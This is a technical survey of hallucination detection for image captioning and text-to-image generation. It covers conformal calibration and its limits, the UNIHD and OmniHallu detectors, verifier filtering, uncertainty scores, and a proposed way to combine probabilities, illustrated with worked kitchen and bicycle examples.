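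If readers can check the image, flagging claims that score below the threshold would avoid this loss. Flagging would also suit generated images, where a low score for a claim from the prompt means the image needs repair. However, the two studies of VLMs cover only text about images, so they don't show how well a threshold would work for generated images.

### What the guarantee covers, and what breaks it

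The guarantee holds on average over data like the calibration set. If 80% of the photos are ordinary indoor scenes and ConfLVLM succeeds on 95% of them, it can fail on 30% of the rest and still reach 90% overall. Li and colleagues point out that this could matter for fairness between groups of patients. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration examples, the true success rate of a particular threshold typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

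The guarantee can fail in a new domain because false claims there may look more convincing. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* describes this problem for citations whose passages are on topic but don't support the claim. Recalibrating on such cases restored the guarantee, but people then had to review more claims. A threshold set on holiday photos could fail on X-rays for the same reason.

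A new model also requires new calibration, and even a change of settings can require it. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) studied changes in temperature and in the numerical precision of a model's weights. When these settings differed between calibration and use, the share of conformal predictions that included the right answer (coverage) averaged 64% and fell to 51% at worst. Users of a commercial model may not know when its provider changes these settings.

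Wrong labels can make the threshold too strict or too lenient. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 15% of the calibration labels at random, the share of false claims among those that remained fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%, but the share of empty answers rose from 25% to 77%. Many true claims with high scores were now labelled false, which raised the threshold. Systematic mistakes can have the opposite effect. If the labelling program never marks wrong counts as false, the threshold does nothing to limit them, and the guarantee still appears to hold when the same program labels the test data.

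*A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic labels with radiologists' judgements of 970 generated reports, ten for each of 97 X-ray studies. Scores from CheXbert, a program that compares the findings in a generated report with those in a reference report, did not correlate positively with the radiologists' judgements. The researchers then used CheXbert to calibrate two methods that return a set of reports meant to include at least one acceptable report.

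With a target of 70%, one method succeeded in 67% to 68% of studies and returned about five of the ten reports, while the other succeeded in 75% to 76% but returned nearly all ten. These rates are weak evidence that the labels worked, even though they are close to the target, because a set of five or more reports will often include an acceptable one by chance. The radiologists also judged 30 of the 97 reference reports unacceptable, so even a perfect comparison with the references would have produced some wrong labels.

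## Building the scores into one detector for text and images

Once every score is a probability of error, a program can combine several scores for one claim, whether the claim comes from a caption or an image prompt. Existing detectors that cover both kinds of claim rely mostly on outside tools and language models that evaluate the evidence. One also uses a model's confidence to decide which outputs need a full check.

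### The same task in both directions

Chen, Wang and colleagues use one task definition for both image-to-text and text-to-image generation. The input is an image v, a text x and the claims c₁, …, cₙ in that text. The detector labels each claim hallucinatory or non-hallucinatory and gives a reason. For image-to-text, v is the user's photo and x is the model's answer. For text-to-image, x is the user's prompt and v is the image the model generated.

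The kitchen caption has four claims, and only the one about the bowl should get the label "hallucinatory". The bicycle prompt also has four: the bicycle is red, the door is blue, the bicycle is against the door, and there are three birds on the roof. Only the claim about the birds should get the label.

An editor would fix the caption by deleting the bowl and the picture by adding a bird, even though both errors get the same label. The available scores also differ, because only the captioning model assigns probabilities to words. A shared list of claims therefore makes the verdicts comparable, but not the scores.

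### UNIHD and its tools

UNIHD, which Chen, Wang and colleagues built in 2024, works in four stages:

1. A VLM (GPT-4V or Gemini) splits the text into claims.
2. The same VLM writes questions about each claim for the tools that could check it.
3. The tools run in parallel. Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts any object name, locates objects. MAERec reads writing in the image, and a Google search looks up facts. For colours, positions and actions, the VLM answers the question itself.
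4. The VLM receives the image, the claims and all the evidence in one prompt, then labels each claim and explains the label.

For the kitchen caption, the program might send "cat, table, chair, bowl" to the object detector and "What is the table made of?" to the VLM. If the detector finds a cat, a table and two chairs but no bowl, that is evidence against the fourth claim.

To test UNIHD, the researchers built MHaluBench, which has 200 image captions, 200 answers to questions about images, and 220 generated images. The texts came from three open-weight VLMs and the images from DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. Three annotators labelled the claims. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and correct claims, on a scale of 0 to 100. In the self-checks, the VLM judges the claims without tools.

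| Detector | Image-to-text | Text-to-image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, self-check | 62.3 | 53.0 |
| Gemini, self-check with two worked examples | 74.7 | 71.6 |
| Gemini, UNIHD | 77.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4V, self-check | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4V, self-check with two worked examples | 79.1 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4V, UNIHD | 81.6 | 85.8 |

With GPT-4V, the tools mainly helped the detector find more errors. It caught 85% of hallucinated claims for text and 87% for images, up from 80% and 75% with the better self-check, while precision rose by about half a point. The gains were largest for scene text and facts. Detection hardly improved for attributes, probably because the "tool" for attributes is the same VLM that gives the verdict, so its answer adds little independent evidence.

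The experiments used the benchmark's ready-made claims, so these results don't include errors lost in splitting the text.

Chen, Wang and colleagues describe two types of failure. In one, a tool returns wrong or useless evidence and the VLM follows it. In the other, the evidence is right but the VLM keeps its original answer. In both cases, the VLM gives the evidence the wrong weight. UNIHD has no explicit rule for weighting evidence, so it passes everything to the VLM as text and relies on the VLM to weigh it.

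The survey by Chen and colleagues lists only one other unified detector, the Cross-graph Siamese Network of Fei and colleagues (2024). This detector turns the image and the text into scene graphs, in which objects are nodes and relations are links, and compares the two. In the kitchen example, the bowl would be a node in the text's graph but not in the image's. The comparison works the same way in both directions, but it depends on the program that builds the graphs. If that program misses a bowl that is in the image, a correct caption mentioning the bowl looks wrong.

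### OmniHallu

*OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) extended this approach to video and sound. Its benchmark has 10,000 samples in six tasks: describing images, videos and audio clips, and generating each of them from text. Half of the samples involve images, and 60% of all samples are descriptions. The image descriptions came from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, InternVL2.5-78B, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the generated images came from DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Midjourney v6.

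Three annotators reviewed each sample, and the researchers kept it only if all three agreed, which removed 24.3% of the samples. This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the ambiguous cases, where a detector would have the most trouble and a good uncertainty score would be most useful.

The detector has three stages. GPT-4.1 first splits the caption or prompt into claims. On 300 samples, its claims covered 96% of the human-written claims for images, and 92% on average across images, video and audio. Models called "experts" then check each claim. For images, Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro checks whether objects are present, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B, InternVL2.5-78B and GPT-4.1 vote on attributes, relations and events. Finally, GPT-5.2 uses the votes, the evidence and the experts' confidence to give a verdict with a reason.

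The table shows macro-F1 for individual claims. UNIHD works only for images, and the self-check column gives the best result for each task.

| Task | Best self-check | UNIHD with GPT-4.1 | OmniHallu with GPT-4.1 | OmniHallu with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text | 76.9 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 83.0 |
| Text-to-image | 75.2 | 78.5 | 76.8 | 81.8 |
| Video-to-text | 70.1 | – | 71.8 | 77.1 |
| Text-to-video | 68.4 | – | 69.9 | 75.6 |
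| Audio-to-text | 66.3 | – | 67.6 | 74.1 |
| Text-to-audio | 65.3 | – | 67.2 | 73.4 |

OmniHallu's improvement over UNIHD on images in the last column seems to come entirely from the reasoning model. When GPT-4.1 gives the final verdict in both systems, OmniHallu scores 0.4 points lower than UNIHD on image-to-text and 1.7 points lower on text-to-image. Nobody tested UNIHD with GPT-5.2. On video and audio, OmniHallu with GPT-4.1 beats the self-checks by 1.3 to 1.9 points, though those self-checks used other models.

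In OmniHallu, errors in text are about one point easier to detect than errors in generated images, so the two tasks are about equally hard. In MHaluBench, GPT-4V found errors in generated images more easily, and Chen, Wang and colleagues suggested that this was because generated pictures are simpler than photos. OmniHallu's images come from newer generators and different prompts, so neither result shows that one task is easier in general.

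Yang and colleagues also tested the system without splitting content into claims, and macro-F1 fell by 7.9 points on image-to-text and 7.5 on text-to-image. Some of this loss comes from the measure itself, because a single verdict on the kitchen caption can't be right about both the cat and the bowl. Removing the vote among several experts lowered macro-F1 by 5.3 points on each task.

Voting helps less than it would if the experts made independent mistakes. The image-to-text score was 77.6 with one expert and 83.0 with three, while three independent judges who are each right 77.6% of the time would produce a correct majority 87% of the time. The comparison is rough because macro-F1 isn't quite the same as accuracy and GPT-5.2 can overrule the vote, but shared errors are likely. All three voting models also wrote some of the captions in the benchmark, so they sometimes judge their own mistakes.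 Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a majority vote can't correct an error that all the experts share.

Object errors were the easiest to detect, followed by attribute, event and relation errors. Most of the remaining mistakes on images involved small or largely hidden objects and subtle differences in attributes.

### Skipping the experts on easy claims

Checking a sample with the full system requires five to eight calls to outside models, takes about 15 seconds and costs about $0.12. To reduce the time and expense, Yang and colleagues trained a smaller verifier, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that labels a claim as supported or unsupported, or abstains. If the verifier's confidence is above 0.85, the system accepts the label and skips the experts.

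For training, the researchers drew eight judgements per claim and reinforced those that earned more than the group's average reward. The reward has three parts:

R = 1.0 × match with the true label + 0.7 × agreement with the experts + 0.3 × calibration

The calibration part penalises high confidence when the experts' evidence conflicts. The next table shows what happens without each part.

| Reward | Macro-F1 | ECE |
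|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 78.9 | 0.042 |
| Without true labels | 74.2 | 0.085 |
| Without agreement with the experts | 71.6 | 0.112 |
| Without calibration | 77.1 | 0.154 |

Removing the calibration part lowers macro-F1 by only 1.8 points but nearly quadruples ECE. This is serious for a filter, because an overconfident verifier passes the 0.85 threshold on claims it often gets wrong, and those claims never reach the experts. Agreement with the experts matters more for macro-F1 than the true labels do, which suggests that the verifier mostly learns to imitate the experts and may learn their mistakes too.

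The verifier can work alone, as a filter, or as a way of reweighting the experts' votes:

| Use of the verifier | Macro-F1 | Samples that need the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 78.9 | 0% |
| Filter at 0.85 | 80.5 | 34.2% |
| Reweighting votes | 83.2 | 100% |

The filter reduces the average cost to about $0.05 per sample and the time to about 6 seconds. The cost is consistent with the other figures, since 34.2% of $0.12 is about $0.04, which leaves about $0.01 for the verifier. Checking the whole benchmark would cost about $500 instead of $1,200.

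It is less clear how much accuracy the filter loses, because the table doesn't list the tasks it covers. In the main results, the full system averages 77.5 over all six tasks. If the verifier's figures also covered all six, both the filter and the small verifier alone would beat the full system, which the filter is meant to approximate. Qwen2.5-VL doesn't accept audio, so the figures probably leave out at least the audio tasks. The full system averages 79.4 on images and video, and 82.4 on images alone. Depending on which average is the right comparison, the filter loses either about two points or nothing. It is also unclear which average to compare with the 83.2 for reweighted votes.

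### The verifier's uncertainty and the generator's

OmniHallu applies the 0.85 threshold to the confidence of a verifier, a model that examines the finished output. It uses no token probabilities, attention weights or repeated samples from the model that generated the caption or image. Its results support using the verifier's uncertainty, but they don't show whether adding the generator's uncertainty would improve detection.

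*Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026) also tests a verifier, a detector trained to write out the wrong span in a caption. Its confidence is the geometric mean of the span's token probabilities. Among the corrections in the top quarter by confidence, people judged that 92% improved the caption, compared with 52% in the bottom quarter. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for predicting whether a correction improved the caption, but only 0.62 for whether it reduced hallucination.

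Wang and Lai's caption system provides the best evidence for adding the generator's internal signals. It combines a score from the VLM's internal vectors with the VLM's answers about the objects it mentioned. The answers alone reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, and the combination reached 0.92 to 0.96.

The average gain is small, but the gain is larger where it is most needed, on confident errors. These are invented objects that the VLM confirms when asked again. The internal score placed 68% to 82% of them among the riskiest 35% of mentions, compared with only 17% to 29% of the real objects that the VLM also confirmed. Among mentions with similar answers, the answers alone had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.77, and adding the internal vectors raised it to 0.65 to 0.86. The rank correlation between the two signals was 0.46 to 0.76, so they overlap only partly.

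### Scores from the generator in both directions

As of December 2026, no published detector appears to label individual claims in both directions using the generator's own scores. Several methods come close.

*Uncertainty-o*, by Zhang and colleagues, covers both directions but gives only one score per output. Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, make more use of the generator's internals. They sample k outputs, take the generator's own vector for each, and compute

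U = (1/2k) log det(ΦΦᵀ + εI) + (α/k) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

The rows of Φ are the vectors, pᵢ is the probability of output i, ε is a small constant for numerical stability, and α balances the two terms. The determinant measures the volume that the vectors span, so the first term is high when the outputs differ in meaning. The second term is high when the model gave each output a low probability. For two outputs whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.95, the determinant is about 1 − 0.95² = 0.10, compared with 0.96 at a similarity of 0.20.

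With LLaVA-1.5-13B, the average AUROC on five sets of questions about images was 0.80, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. For image generation, Lau and colleagues used NExT-GPT and AnyGPT, two models that can read and produce several kinds of data. Their score followed image quality more closely than the other measures they tested, including PUNC. But they measured quality with CLIP-Score, which correlated only weakly with human ratings in tests by Qin and colleagues. Lau and colleagues' score also covers whole outputs, and it can't detect an error that the model repeats with high probability.

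A model that both reads and draws images could check its own pictures claim by claim. *MODUS* (2026) describes such a model. It draws several candidate pictures and tries to locate each requested object in them, and a program keeps the picture with the highest confidence. The paper reports that this confidence often reflects whether the objects are there, and sometimes their approximate number or position, but it supports this with example pictures and gives no detection rates.

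*Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026) measures the probability the model assigns to each word of the prompt when given the picture it generated. For the bicycle picture, "three" should get a lower probability if the model detects two birds. The paper averages these probabilities into a training reward but doesn't test whether a low probability identifies a word that the picture fails to match.

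Such self-checks fail when a model makes the same mistake when reading an image and when drawing one. *Unison* (2026), a benchmark for models of this type, calls this "spurious consistency". In its example, a picture and its description show five people, but the model counts six and then draws six, so the drawing would pass a self-check.

*ScalingAR* (2025) reports that when generators draw images token by token, badly drawn regions often have high token entropy. But *Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) points out that harmless textures such as grass and leaves can have high entropy too.

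*TIE* (2026) uses the prompt instead, computing an entropy from the text encoder's vector for each word. It finds that concepts with higher entropy are more often missing from the picture. "Bicycle" and "birds" get separate values, but these values are the same for every picture generated from that prompt. Entropy is also higher for concepts named later in the prompt, which tend to disappear more often anyway. As with captions, a fair test would have to show that entropy predicts missing concepts better than word position does.

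### What a detector can do with a score

The best-tested use of the scores is deciding which claims to check. OmniHallu shows that filtering claims by a verifier's confidence can remove about two thirds of the expert calls. Filtering by the generator's token entropy would be riskier because it misses errors the generator makes confidently. With either score, the detector should still look up facts that aren't visible in the picture, and it could check a small random sample of the skipped claims to estimate how many errors get through.

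A score can also serve as evidence alongside the tools' results. OmniHallu's final model already receives the experts' confidence, but no experiment tests the model without it. UNIHD's second type of failure suggests that a language model may not give the right weight to "probability of error: 0.7" in its prompt. It seems better to compute the probability with a formula and have the language model explain the result.

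Finally, the detector can use scores to weight its experts' votes. If experts make independent errors and are right with probability a, the best weight for each vote is ln(a / (1 − a)). An expert that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the better expert should outvote two weaker ones. Yang and colleagues weighted votes equally because their experts perform about equally well and they had no reliable way to calibrate confidence across models.

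*CUSP* (2026) makes entropies easier to compare across models by grouping all the models' sampled answers together before computing each model's entropy. But weighting models by low entropy would give the most weight to a model that repeats one wrong answer, so the weights should come from performance on labelled claims.

### A design for both directions

The following design combines these parts. No experiment has tested it as a whole.

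1. **Extract the claims.** Split the caption or prompt, record which words each claim came from, and note whether it concerns an object, attribute, number, relation, written text or fact.
2. **Score each direction separately.** For captions, use the token entropy of the decisive word, a grounding score and a second VLM's answer. For generated images, use the failure rate of the same claim across a batch of pictures, a VLM's answer about this picture, and an object detector's result.
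3. **Calibrate each score.** Fit a separate map, such as isotonic regression, from each score to a probability of error. Captions and generated images need their own maps even when the same VLM checks both, because its mistakes on photos may differ from those on drawings.
4. **Combine the probabilities** with weights that allow for overlap between the scores, then check the calibration of the result.
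5. **Decide what to do.** Accept claims with a low probability of error, flag those with a high one, and send the rest to more expensive checks.
6. **Prepare a fallback** that doesn't use the generator's internals.

*Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) offers a simple way to divide the images, with 53% for fitting detectors, 13% for setting the threshold and 33% for the final test. It sets the threshold so that each detector flags 10% of mentions in the 13% group, which makes detectors easy to compare but ignores how harmful different errors are.

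Step 4 needs the most care. Let b be the usual error rate for this type of claim and pᵢ the probability of error according to score i alone. With L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the combined probability p follows from

L(p) = L(b) + Σᵢ wᵢ × [L(pᵢ) − L(b)]

If the scores make independent errors, every weight is 1. Suppose b is 10% and two scores each put the probability of error at 40%. Weights of 1 give a combined probability of 80%. But if the second score repeats the first, it adds no evidence, so the answer should stay at 40%, which corresponds to weights of 0.5. Real scores lie between these two cases.

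A logistic regression can learn the weights from labelled claims, as in the classifier that Chen, Yang and colleagues trained on their seven scores and word position. Balancing the training data first, as Zohrabi and colleagues do for HaloProbe, reduces the scores' overlap with word position.

### When the generator is closed

If a commercial model's internals aren't available, the program should switch to a combiner trained without the scores that depend on them. Entering zero for a missing entropy would mean that the model was certain. Training both combiners on the same claims also makes it possible to measure how much the generator's scores add, by the difference in AUPRC, a comparison that existing systems lack.

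Other signals can replace some of what is missing. *UHP Detection* (2026) needs only a VLM's answers. It measures several kinds of consistency among them and trains a small classifier on the pattern, on the grounds that different hallucinations produce different kinds of variation. *HalluWord* (2026) trains one outside VLM to mark wrong words in responses from many models. This avoids a problem with detectors built on internal vectors, since one model's vectors are not directly compatible with another's.

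An open-weight model can also process the closed model's answers and supply substitute vectors and probabilities. Lau and colleagues tested this substitution on LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose own signals were available for comparison. Different substitutes gave an AUROC of 0.840 to 0.875, compared with 0.876 for the model's own signals. Calibration worsened more when the substitute was very different, but a small labelled set largely restored it. Substitution thus preserves the ranking of answers better than the probabilities, so each closed model needs its own calibration data. These results are for whole answers, and the substitution may work less well for single words.

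### The kitchen caption

Suppose 10% of claims in captions are wrong, and the combiner has learned weights of 0.4 for token entropy, 0.5 for the grounding score and 0.8 for the verifier. In the table, each score's column gives the calibrated probability of error based on that score alone, and the last column gives the combined result.

| Claim | Token entropy | Grounding | Verifier | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
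| There is a cat on the table | 5% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| The table is wooden | 10% | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| There are two chairs | 15% | not used | 8% | 10% |
| There is a bowl of fruit | 4% | 35% | 70% | 65% |

The bowl is one of the safest claims by token entropy, but the other two scores outweigh that. Grounding isn't used for the chairs because it can't check a number. A filter like OmniHallu's, which accepts any label that is more than 85% certain, passes the first three claims and sends only the bowl to the object detector.

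Suppose the detector finds no bowl, which happens in 95% of photos without one and in 10% of photos with one. The odds of an error rise by a factor of 9.5, which raises its probability from 65% to 95%. This assumes that the detector and the verifier make independent mistakes. If a real bowl were small and half hidden, both might miss it, and the 95% estimate of an error would be too high.

With a closed model, only the verifier's 70% would be available, so the generator's scores make little difference here. They matter more if the verifier also misses the error. If it put the bowl's probability of error at 8%, combining it with the generator's scores would raise that to 12%, but the bowl would still pass the filter.

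### The bicycle picture

For the picture, the detector uses the generator's error rate on the same claim. With the rates assumed earlier, the generator draws the wrong number of birds 60% of the time, and the verifier's count of two birds raises the probability of an error to 92%.

An object detector then finds two birds on the roof. It gives this result for 85% of pictures with two birds and 15% of pictures with three. If this were independent evidence, it would raise the probability to 99%. But overlapping birds can cause errors in both models, so the combiner might give the detector half weight, which would bring the probability to 97%. The program flags "three birds" in the prompt and marks the whole roof for editing.

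If the generator got this claim wrong only 5% of the time, the same evidence from the verifier and the detector would raise the probability of an error to only 50%. The program should then count again on an enlarged crop before it redraws anything.

Closed access is less of an obstacle here for an image generator than for a captioning model, because the batch requires only finished pictures. The drawback is that the program has to generate perhaps ten pictures when the user wants one. A service could instead record how often its generator fails at each type of claim, such as "three of the same animal", and use that rate as the starting probability.
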